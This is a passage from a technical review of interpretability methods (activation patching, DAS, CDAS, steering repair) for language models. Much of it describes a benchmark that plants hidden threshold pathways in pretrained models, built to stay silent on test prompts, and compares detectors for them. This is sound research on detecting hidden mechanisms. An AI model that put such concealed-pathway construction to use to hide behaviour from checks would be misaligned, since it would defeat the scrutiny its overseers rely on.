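and learns to predict e − z, the direction from the state to the noise. To repair a steered state, Luo and colleagues mix it with noise at t = 0.5 and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise wipes out some of the state's detail, and the model fills it in with what natural states usually contain. More noise allows larger corrections but preserves less of the intended change.

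The procedure does little damage to states that need no repair. When Luo and colleagues applied it to ordinary states in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when they used a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions instead. Another language model also scored steered text as more fluent with repair than without it, at the same strength of the intended concept. When they steered a chat model towards an "evil" persona, a steering coefficient of 3 with repair gave the same fluency score as a coefficient of 2 without it.

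These experiments test steering, where the aim is good text. Using the repair to study mechanism raises a further problem, because the repair changes the intervention. If two coordinates normally vary together, patching only the first breaks their usual pairing. The repair is likely to restore that pairing, either by changing the second coordinate too or by undoing the patch, so the output no longer shows what the first coordinate does by itself. The diffusion model also handles one token at a time and receives no information about the prompt, so a repaired state may be natural in general but wrong for its sentence.

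### Matching the output distribution

CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, constrains the output instead of the state. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), CDAS patches the same way as DAS but trains the patch to reproduce the source run's next-token probabilities. It measures the mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Bao and colleagues argue that objectives which maximise a probability make steering prone to overfitting.

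Suppose the source run gives "Paris" a probability of 80% and "Rome" the other 20%. If a patch raises "Paris" from 80% to 99%, the DAS loss falls from 0.22 to 0.01, so training rewards a larger effect than the source input has. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched and source outputs rises from 0 to about 0.06, which penalises the overshoot. Other objectives aimed at a target effect would also penalise it.

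Comparing whole distributions can also reveal side effects on other answers, such as the raised score for class C in the small ReLU network with a context input. If the scores are treated as logits and the context is 0.5, the probability of class C is 28% for the patched B₁ and 19% for A₁. CDAS would penalise this difference.

However, matching the output does not keep the state natural. CDAS does no more than DAS to prevent the state (3, 2, 1) in the three-unit network.

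### Why a small divergence can still be harmful

Grant and colleagues concede that lowering divergence "only reduces the risk surface" and does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. Liu and Chen similarly criticize the loss for reducing divergence overall without targeting the harmful part.

In the ReLU network, for example, the two class-A states average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which would serve as h_CL. Mean-difference patching moves B₁ into class A through a hidden pathway and B₂ through a native unit. Both patched states differ from the average by 0.5 in the fourth coordinate, so L_CL is −0.34 for both and does not distinguish the two routes. L_CL is −0.18 for A₁, so the loss is lower for a state that depends on a hidden pathway than for a natural member of the class.

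Fully minimising L_CL would move the patched state to the average, which this network assigns to class B. Only the DAS loss would keep it in class A, and that loss can be low whichever route produces the answer. Small departures from natural states are probably still safer than large ones, since a silent unit turns on only when its signal passes a threshold. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers, which Liu and Chen also tried, more directly targets the place where a hidden pathway would show up.

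### Experiments that need unnatural states

Some questions cannot be answered with natural states alone. In the three-unit network, the second unit's only natural value is 0, so an experimenter has to insert an unnatural value, such as 1, to find out that the unit can affect the output and is dormant rather than disconnected. Grant and colleagues make the same point about null spaces, where an experimenter may want to intervene deliberately to check that the network ignores them.

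Redwood Research distinguishes between the claim that a network never uses an unimportant component's activations and the weaker claim that those activations carry no information relevant to the task. The natural test of the first claim is to replace the activations with huge numbers, but in practice this would destroy the model's behaviour, so Redwood Research tests the weaker claim. Resampling suits this claim because it preserves the activations' usual range of values and breaks only their connection with the input.

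Correlated features cause a similar difficulty. If two features always rise and fall together, an experimenter cannot tell from natural states which of them a later layer reads. The experimenter has to change one without the other, which creates a state that the network never produces. The counterfactual latent loss cannot help, because it averages natural states that have the intended combination of values, and here there are none.

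## Detecting hidden pathways planted in language models

Nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary language model worked through a hidden pathway, so a detector can't be checked against known answers. Liu and Chen built a benchmark with known answers by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. Their preprint appeared in September 2026 with results for GPT-2 small, and a second version in October added Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. This preprint is the only source for the benchmark and its results.

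### Building a pathway that the benchmark prompts never use

The benchmark has two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The base and source prompts differ only in the number or gender of the noun. Liu and Chen keep the pairs that the model answers correctly with a logit difference of more than 1 in either direction.

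They patch the residual stream at one layer and plant the pathway two or four layers later. Let x be the normalised input to the MLP at that later layer, at the last token. A planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b),

where u is a direction of length 1. To set b, they calculate u·x for every benchmark prompt and go slightly above the highest value, by between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations. The unit therefore outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt, and the model answers all of them as before.

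For example, suppose that u·x has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 4 on these prompts, and that the threshold b is 4.5. A patch that raises u·x to 5.5, one standard deviation above the threshold, turns the unit on. Liu and Chen scale the unit's output so that an excess of this size changes the logit difference by about 3.

Each configuration (a combination of task, patched location, pathway and random seed) has 24 such units. Half of them respond to directions in which x varies a lot, so a patch can turn them on by going too far along an ordinary direction. The other half respond to directions in which x hardly varies, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Half of the 24 units push the model towards one of the two answers. Where u carries information about the answer, these units push towards the answer that u normally accompanies, which makes a patch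 look more successful than it is. The rest push in random directions.

There are four families of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output:

- Silent pathways consist of new units that write directly to the residual stream.
- Hijack pathways feed the signal into one existing MLP neuron that has a strong effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same signal over 64 existing neurons.
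- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and clip each one so that it stays within its natural range. The signal is ten times stronger to make up for the clipping.

Pathways in the first three families are visible, meaning they push individual units outside their natural range when active. An in-range pathway keeps each unit within its natural range, and only the combination of values is unnatural. For example, if two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but are never high together, an in-range pathway might set both to 1.

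### Labelling every patch

Liu and Chen run each patch twice, once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. If LD is the logit difference with the pathways on and LD_off the one with them off, the patch is pathway-dominated when

sign(LD) × (LD − LD_off) > |LD|/2,

which means that the planted units supply more than half of the margin behind the answer. A wrong-mechanism success is a patch that gives the source answer with the pathways on and the other answer with them off.

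Suppose a patch should make the model answer "she" and gives a logit difference of 2 in favour of "she". If turning off the pathways lowers the difference to 0.8, the patch is pathway-dominated but would have succeeded without them. If the difference falls to −1, the patch succeeded only because of the planted units, which makes it a wrong-mechanism success. Every wrong-mechanism success is also pathway-dominated, but the first case shows that the reverse does not hold.

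A configuration in the main experiments contains 1,500 patches of several kinds. Some replace the whole state, and others add the mean difference between the two classes, multiplied by as much as five. Others move the state along DAS directions learned on the unmodified model, by 0.2 to 4 times the usual distance, or use mixtures of these directions with random natural ones. For the remaining patches, Liu and Chen train DAS on the model that contains the planted pathways.

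### How the detectors work

A detector gives each patch a score, which should be higher for wrong-mechanism successes than for genuine ones. Liu and Chen evaluate the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1 and two genuine ones score 2 and 0, the detector orders three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

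The simplest detectors measure how far the patched state lies from natural states at the patched location. One measures the distance to the nearest natural state. Another, the local-PCA distance, fits a flat surface through 30 neighbouring natural states and measures how far the patched state lies from that surface. The Mahalanobis distance scales the departure in each direction by how much natural states vary in that direction, so a small move where they vary little can count for more than a large move where they vary a lot.

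Grant and colleagues had proposed a test, their Algorithm 1, that combines distance with an effect on the output. It has four steps:

1. Find the patched state's nearest neighbours among the natural states of the target class.
2. Fit a flat surface through them and move the patched state to the nearest point on it. The vector v is the part of the patched state that this removes.
3. Add v to a range of natural states and record the largest change in output.
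4. Classify v as harmless if that change is within a chosen tolerance, and as harmful otherwise.

In the small ReLU network, mean-difference patching moves B₁ into class A through a silent unit and B₂ through a native one. The surface for class A is the line through its two natural states, so v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for B₁ and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for B₂. By calculation, adding the B₁ vector to the four natural states changes the score by at most 0.5, and adding the B₂ vector changes it by at most 0.25. A tolerance between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore correctly classifies only the B₁ patch as harmful, while a tolerance of 0 classifies both as harmful.

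Grant and colleagues warn that the algorithm only approximates harmlessness, especially where a change has effects in untested contexts. The second step can also miss harmful patches because the flat surface extends without limit. A patch that goes too far along a direction within the surface leaves v = 0, so the algorithm classifies it as harmless even if the overshoot turns on a planted unit.

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead. Using natural prompts for each answer, they first record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile. They then repeat the patched run and clamp each neuron to the range for the answer that the patch produced. They do this layer by layer, so later layers receive the clamped values. If LD_clamp is the resulting logit difference,

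HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamp)) / M,

where M is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If clamping lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.5 and M is 2.5, HPC is 1, so the decision has lost one typical natural margin.

In the ReLU network, clamping turns off the silent unit that makes B₁ succeed but doesn't change B₂, because B₂'s units are all within the range of the natural class-A states. HPC therefore distinguishes the two routes, which projection onto the convex hull did not. HPC is also 0 for any change in the null space of the next layer.

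This version, range clamping, covers every later neuron, while strict clamping covers only those that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same answer. A third version, local projection, addresses unnatural combinations of activations. It moves each layer's activations onto a flat surface through their 30 nearest natural neighbours before clamping them. Liu and Chen also measure how far the later activations lie from natural ones, as a baseline that involves no causal test.

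### Which detectors find the wrong-mechanism successes

The table gives AUROC among successful patches on the gender task. The ranges cover the three visible families, and the results for the larger models are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Local-PCA distance, visible | Range clamping, visible | Local-PCA distance, in-range | Range clamping, in-range | Local projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
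| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.30 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On this task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances at the patched location do worse than guessing in every row, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. Patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were therefore usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the agreement task, the two distances also scored below chance in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, and near chance in the two Pythia models.

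The result holds only when the analysis is limited to successful patches. When Liu and Chen include failed patches, nearest-neighbour distance scores 0.74 or 0.75 at identifying pathway-dominated patches, for visible pathways on GPT-2 small's gender task. Distance therefore gives some indication that a patch has activated a planted pathway, but it does not help an experimenter decide which successful patches to trust.

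The other detectors that start from the patched location are inconsistent. Among successes, Algorithm 1 scores between 0.23 and 0.87 across models, tasks and pathways. Mahalanobis distance scores between 0.60 and 0.82 in GPT-2 small, but about 0.3 on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Range clamping scores between 0.82 and 1.00 on visible pathways across both tasks and all four models. Liu and Chen treat these pathways as a sanity check because they have the property that range clamping tests for. For the silent family, clamping the planted units to their natural value of 0 is almost the same as switching them off, which is how the label is obtained. The hijack and distributed families are somewhat harder because they use neurons that are also active on ordinary prompts. Strict clamping mostly ignores such neurons and scores 0.51 to 0.77.

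The comparison with the non-causal baseline, which measures how unusual the later activations are, is more informative. The baseline's AUROC for visible pathways is 0.86 to 0.99 across all patches, but only 0.57 to 0.94 among successful patches. Unusual activity is common in patched runs, and clamping shows whether the decision depends on it.

Range clamping mostly fails to detect in-range pathways, which are the real test of a detector. On the agreement task, it scores 0.94 in GPT-2 small but only about 0.65 in the other three models. Local projection scores higher in those three, with 0.83 in Pythia-1.4B, 0.75 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector is reliably better than chance, and few configurations produced enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen consider detecting in-range pathways an open problem.

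They tested harmless divergence separately in a small synthetic network. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the patches that depended on a planted pathway, then counted how many changes in the null space it flagged by mistake. The three distances flagged 93% to 100% of these changes, Algorithm 1 flagged 4%, and HPC flagged none.

### How stable the scores are

The AUROC figures are averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pool all the patches, range clamping's AUROC for visible pathways on GPT-2 small's gender task falls from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Part of this drop may come from the pooling method, which replaces each score with its rank within its configuration. Suppose that nine of ten successes in one configuration are wrong-mechanism successes, but only one of ten in another. A detector that ranks the successes perfectly within each configuration would then have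 a pooled AUROC of 0.68, because a middle rank belongs to a wrong-mechanism success in the first configuration but not in the second. The local-PCA distance stays below 0.5 for GPT-2 small whether the results are averaged or pooled.

Results for a single configuration can change a lot. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 small configuration with the same code and random seed on a different graphics processor. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853, and range clamping's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They attribute this to small numerical differences that affect DAS training and the calculation of principal directions. The ordering of the detection methods was steadier, with range clamping scoring at least 0.26 higher than the local-PCA distance in the three larger models for every seed, task and visible family.

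### A rule based on distance and effect

A simpler rule for separating harmless from pernicious divergence comes from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library released in April 2026 for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An experimenter patches a component between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and measures how much the score changes.

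The library computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation a,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. It flags the patch if D is above 2. A flagged patch counts as pernicious if it changes the score by at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and as harmless if the effect is smaller. The library also reports a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components with a pernicious patch, and warns the user if it is below 0.7.

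A genuine patch can easily meet both conditions. If a component carries the information behind the preference, replacing its output should have a large effect, so the size of the effect cannot separate the native pathway from a hidden one. That leaves only the distance D to separate them, and a threshold of 2 is far too low for a space with many dimensions. With an accurate covariance matrix, the average of D² over natural activations equals the number of dimensions. Activations in the two reward models that Nadaf tests have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation has D ≈ √4,096 = 64. The rule would therefore classify almost any patch with a noticeable effect as pernicious, including one that inserts a natural activation.

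A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but would not fix the problem Liu and Chen found. A genuine success can be far from natural states, and a patch that works through a hidden pathway can be close to them. Nadaf calls the tool "a partial mitigation, not a solution", and the paper's experiments do not measure how often the tool's classifications are right.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

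Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways to see which route the learned direction would use. The table gives ranges over the three visible families. The "planted share" is the percentage of successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Gender: success rate | Gender: planted share | Agreement: success rate | Agreement: planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87–91% | 90–95% | 62–69% | 0.2–7% |
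| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 72–76% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 67–72% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 30–38% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, between 81% and 100% of the successes relied mainly on the planted units. On the agreement task, the share was much lower in GPT-2 small, where Liu and Chen describe the natural signal as strong, but higher in the larger models.

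A higher success rate also did not indicate a better direction. On the gender task, in-range pathways dominated only 6% to 25% of DAS's successes. In all four models, DAS had a lower success rate with these pathways than with visible ones. In GPT-2 small, it succeeded on 68% of examples with in-range pathways and on 87% to 91% with visible ones. The visible pathways appear to have raised the score by offering an easier route to the right answer.

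A learned direction can act through a planted pathway even if it was learned without one. When Liu and Chen took DAS directions from the unmodified models and applied them with visible pathways present, 31% to 77% of the gender successes were pathway-dominated. Some of those patches move the state up to four times the usual distance, which can push a planted unit past its threshold.

These percentages depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways, since a weaker planted signal would have helped DAS less. The experiment shows that DAS will use a hidden pathway when it provides an easy route, but not that trained models often contain such a route.

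They then tried to remove the genuine route altogether. In restricted DAS, the learned direction must be at right angles to the 32 directions along which the patched states vary most and to the DAS direction from the unmodified model. If those directions contain all the information about gender, any success must come from a different route.

In GPT-2 small, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of gender examples with visible pathways, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated. In the other models it succeeded on 8% to 20%, and at least three quarters of the successes were pathway-dominated. An experimenter who checked only the answers could conclude that the model also represents gender outside its main directions of variation.

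The agreement task shows that the restriction does not always remove the genuine signal. In the two Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples, but only 20% to 51% of those successes were pathway-dominated. The other successes presumably used information about grammatical number that lies outside the 33 excluded directions.

### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

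Liu and Chen also tested a way to prevent DAS from using the planted pathways. For each patch, they measured how far the activations in later MLP layers were from the subspace of natural activations for the predicted answer, and added five times this distance to the DAS loss. Unlike the counterfactual latent loss, this penalty acts on the neurons that a planted pathway would disturb.

They ran this experiment only in GPT-2 small, at one location, with the pathway two layers later. On the gender task, the penalty had these effects with visible pathways:

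| DAS search | Pathway | Success rate | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Silent | 98% → 87% | 98.5% → 4.5% |
| Unrestricted | Hijack | 94% → 88% | 100% → 4.7% |
| Unrestricted | Distributed | 96% → 89% | 100% → 4.5% |
| Restricted | Silent | 52.5% → 41% | 100% → 100% |
| Restricted | Hijack | 66% → 17% | 100% → 100% |
| Restricted | Distributed | 34.5% → 30% | 100% → 92.3% |

With an unrestricted search, the penalty cut the share of pathway-dominated successes to under 5% and lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. Evidently, a direction that worked through the model's own computation was available, but the ordinary DAS loss did not favor it.

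The penalty cannot make DAS find a genuine direction when none is available to the search. When the main gender directions were excluded, the penalty made successes less common, especially those through hijack pathways, but almost all the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. Producing the right answer lowers the DAS loss, and at this penalty strength, that reduction can exceed the penalty for unnatural activity. Liu and Chen therefore advise against trusting restricted searches even with the penalty. On the agreement task, restricted DAS with the penalty succeeded on at most 1% of examples.

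### Checking models without planted pathways

To measure how common such effects are in unmodified models, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to successful patches and counted those with HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removes more than a typical natural margin. They added the name task to the gender and agreement tasks. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes exceeded the threshold in any combination of model, task and method. None did in Qwen2.5-7B, although its gender result comes from only 1,053 successes.

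An HPC above 1 is a strict threshold. If the typical natural margin is 3 and clamping changes a patch's logit difference from 1 to −1, the answer flips but HPC is 0.67. The 0.8% figure therefore reflects strong reliance on out-of-range activity and may exclude weaker reliance that still decides the answer.

Liu and Chen repeated restricted DAS in unmodified models, excluding the top 1, 4 or 32 directions of variation as well as the ordinary DAS direction. In Pythia-6.9B, average success rates were 24% to 33% when only the top direction was excluded, but none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This suggests that the information is spread over more than a few leading directions and that a restricted search can succeed without a hidden pathway.

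The results were different for Qwen2.5-7B. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1 when Liu and Chen excluded the top direction, and 47 of 155 did when they excluded the top four, or about 30% in both cases. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. No successes on the name task had an HPC above 1.

All the suspicious successes in Qwen2.5-7B came from patches at the last token in layer 20. Whole-state and mean-difference patches at the same location produced none, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. The restricted patches had local-PCA distances 2.5 to 7 times those of whole-state patches, and some lost up to six natural margins under clamping. None had a loss above 1 under strict clamping, so they seem to drive normally active neurons outside their usual range instead of turning on dormant ones. About half also had a loss above 1 under local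 projection.

Visible planted pathways produce a similar pattern, but Liu and Chen call these successes only candidates for the wrong mechanism, because they have no planted units to switch off to check the answer. Clamping may also overstate how much a decision depends on unusual activity, since later layers can react to the clamp itself, as in self-repair. The result comes from one location with three random seeds, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are elsewhere in the model.

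To see what the test can miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The test caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. Even if in-range pathways caused 30% of all standard successes in an unmodified model, a 2.6% detection rate would flag only 0.8% of all standard successes. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against strong reliance on out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence about whether the successes rely on unnatural combinations of in-range neurons.

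The test also covers only part of each model. It clamps MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a hidden pathway through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, it examines only every second MLP layer after the patch. All the patches change the residual stream, so we cannot infer from Liu and Chen's low rates how often patches to an MLP's hidden units, like the one Makelov and colleagues studied, succeed through a hidden pathway.

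## Learned directions that outdo the whole state

In an ordinary model, which has no planted pathways to switch off, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned patch with whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect cannot come from a search.

Patching a learned part of a state often changes the output more than patching the whole state. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, scores a patch by how far it shifts the log odds towards the source answer. The median ratio of DAS's score to whole-state patching's score is between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size. Also in 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that a single DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B, on a scale where patching the whole layer scores 100%. If these scores measured contributions to the network's own computation, a part would contribute more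 than the whole.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Let z be the logit difference in favour of the source answer, and let w be its gradient with respect to the patched state. For a small change in the state, z rises by the product of w and that change. As before, whole-state patching moves the state by Δ, and a patch along a direction d of length 1 moves it by d(d·Δ). To first order, their effects are

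G = w·Δ and e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

If d₁, …, d_D are directions at right angles to each other that together span the state, then Δ is the sum of its components along them, and

e(d₁) + … + e(d_D) = w·Δ.

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts add up to a negative number. For example, if w = (3, −1) and Δ = (1, 1), the first coordinate has an effect of 3, the second −1, and the whole state 2.

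Some directions do better than either coordinate. Let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from Δ. Then

e(d) = |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ|[cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)],

which is largest when φ = θ/2, so the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. Its effect is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|).

In the example this is ½(2 + √20) ≈ 3.24, and the direction is about (0.97, 0.23). Patching along it moves the state by (1.17, 0.28). The first coordinate overshoots its source value by 17%, while the second moves only 28% of the way to its own. If the first coordinate held the concept, this mixture would score higher than the concept's own direction.

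The excess can occur without a second feature that opposes the first. Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state or only the first coordinate has an effect of 1, but patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 1.21. The extra 0.21 arises because this patch moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although the two inputs do not differ there.

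If w·Δ = 0, the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect of ½|w||Δ|. That direction is an equal mixture of the direction of Δ, which is disconnected here, and the direction of w, which is dormant. This is the combination that Makelov and colleagues described, with the same factor of ½. (The formula guarantees only that the direction of Δ is disconnected for small changes, whereas their definition covers changes of any size.)

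An excess is still not a test for dormant directions, because a patch can use a hidden pathway without producing one. In the linear network with three hidden units, given inputs of 1 and 5, whole-state patching and the patch through the dormant unit both raise the output by exactly 4, whereas the best direction would raise it by 8.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not its mechanism.

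### What the training objective selects

A learned direction d must work for many pairs of prompts. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ over the pairs. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect any single direction can have, to first order, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the average effect of whole-state patching. The network and the prompts fix the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction falls.

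Tanyel and Ayvaz predicted that the usual DAS loss would push directions towards the top of the range, because the loss keeps falling as the effect grows, until the intended answer is nearly certain. They tested this first on the output of the last block at the last token, which they call the readout. Only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow the readout, so patching the whole state there reproduces the source run's output exactly. The effect of this patch therefore equals T, the change in z from replacing the entire input.

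They tested 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters on 90 tasks, with 1,168 usable model-task combinations. Some direction could exceed T in 1,124 of these, and ordinary DAS exceeded it in 1,096. The median effect of DAS ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. They then changed only the loss, starting from the same initial directions. Training with the squared error between each patch's effect and that pair's total effect brought the result to within a median of 3.0% of T. CDAS, which matches the source run's next-token probabilities, gave medians of 0.91T to 1.06T.

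The angle between w and Δ also predicted the largest possible effect before any training. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median prediction error for each model was between 2.1% and 5.6% of the measured maximum, excluding Gemma-2, which caps its logits. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, at which the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) ≈ 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

The exceptions also fit this account. Of the 28 combinations in which DAS could have exceeded T but did not, 27 came from tasks in which the base answer was always "ever". The models gave that word a median probability of only 0.3% to 0.6%. Lowering its logit would have produced most of the maximum possible effect on the log odds, but it would hardly have raised the probability of the intended answer, and so would hardly have reduced the loss.

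Tanyel and Ayvaz checked whether the excess arose because a second feature lowered the effect of the whole state. CausalGym's grammar tasks, for example, change the noun along with its number ("senators" versus "minister"). On new pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. Testing on new names or new prompts hardly reduced the excess either, because a direction can overshoot in the same way on every prompt. On sentences with a different construction, the excess often disappeared, mostly because no direction could exceed T there.

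Interchange accuracy can hide all of this, because once a patch makes the model prefer the source answer, pushing further does not raise the score. In 317 of the combinations where DAS exceeded T, DAS and whole-state patching both had perfect accuracy.

### Sites where the whole state does nothing

Patching one token inside the network leaves the other tokens in their base state, so whole-state patching usually has an effect smaller than T. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect, G, and the effect of DAS at 18,221 sites in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. A site is the last token of one region of the sentence, such as the subject, at one layer. The DAS effect was larger than G at 16,489 of the sites, by a median of 0.14T.

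A site might matter only in combination with another, so they also patched each site together with one other region at the same layer and subtracted the effect of patching that region alone. G* is the larger of the effects measured with and without the second region. They chose the region using the training pairs and measured the effect on the test pairs. DAS still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even with this help. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T and nine in ten below 0.43T. At 1,147 of the sites, whole-state patching significantly moved the answer in the wrong direction. A map of where DAS succeeds would therefore include many sites where the network passes on little or no information about the answer.

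Much of the excess depends on attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If a token's weight is 1%, its score must rise by about log(1/0.01) = 4.6 for the weight to reach one half. The algebra above also applies to this score, with the score's gradient a in place of w. Whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, which may be zero, while the best direction changes it by ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|). A learned patch can therefore make a head attend to a token that gets almost no weight in either the base run or the whole-state patch.

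To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their values in the base run and repeated the patches. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect, but DAS lost 58% of its summed excess over G. At the 4,300 sites where the whole state had no significant positive effect, DAS lost 75% of its effect. Liu and Chen's clamping test would miss these routes because it covers only MLP neurons.

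The account of attention is better at explaining how such a route can open than at predicting where one will open. It describes the first block that reads the patched state, but the largest rise in attention often came in a later block. Simple measures, such as the length of Δ, predicted the share of an effect that ran through attention about as well as the account did.

Inside the network, changing the objective worked only when the target changed too. When DAS was trained towards T, its effects were still a median of 0.09T above G, close to the 0.11T under the ordinary loss. CDAS, whose target is also the source run's output, still produced effects at 3,720 sites where the whole state had no significant positive effect. Training towards each site's own G brought the effects close to G. This is partly to be expected, because successful training brings effects close to their target. A direction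 with the right effect size can still work through a dormant unit, as in the three-unit network.

A direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching without being trained. Outside the name task, patching along the average difference between the two classes gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but patching along the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times. DAS, which does use training, is simply good at finding directions with this excess effect.

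### Two published results, measured again

On CausalGym, the other methods, such as differences of means and linear probes, rarely exceed whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this in five models, the difference of means scored 0.96 to 0.98 times as high as whole-state patching, up from 0.58 to 0.78 times. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching. Its lead is therefore real, but it mostly reflects effects larger than those the network produces at the same places. CausalGym's own control subtracts the score on a version of each task with arbitrary answers. After that subtraction, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models.

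The original sentiment score of 109.8% could easily be chance, unlike the excess at the readout. Tigges and colleagues' code trains the direction at the adjective but patches it at every token of a layer, and the published score is the best over all layers. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment in the same model, they got 114.7% (95% interval 85.0% to 137.4%). None of the seven models they tried had an interval wholly above 100%. Pythia-410M scored 198.8%, and its interval included 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts.

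### Reporting an effect beside the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned patch:

1. Measure G*, the effect of the whole state at the same site, with its uncertainty.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to G*, and attribute any excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If G* is not above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat that effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

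They also advise repeating the patch with attention frozen. All this takes at most five patched runs per test pair, plus the runs on training pairs used to choose the second region.

The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the first three rows, the prompt is a short film review that contains "sweet" and "cherished", and the source prompt has negative words in their place. The last row uses a sentence that begins "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination". All effects are given as multiples of T.

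| Patched place | Whole state (G*) | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At "sweet", patching the direction learned by DAS has no larger effect than patching the whole state. At "cherished", its effect is more than eight times as large, and freezing attention removes nearly all of it. At "very", patching the whole state has no effect, but freezing attention removes little of the learned direction's effect. Freezing attention therefore shows how much of an excess effect depends on changes in attention, but detecting the excess still requires a comparison with the whole state.

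The check would also flag a direction that other evidence supports. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than patching the whole stream. This shows that the patch overshoots, but it doesn't undermine the evidence for the direction from the heads on either side.

### What whole-state patching can miss

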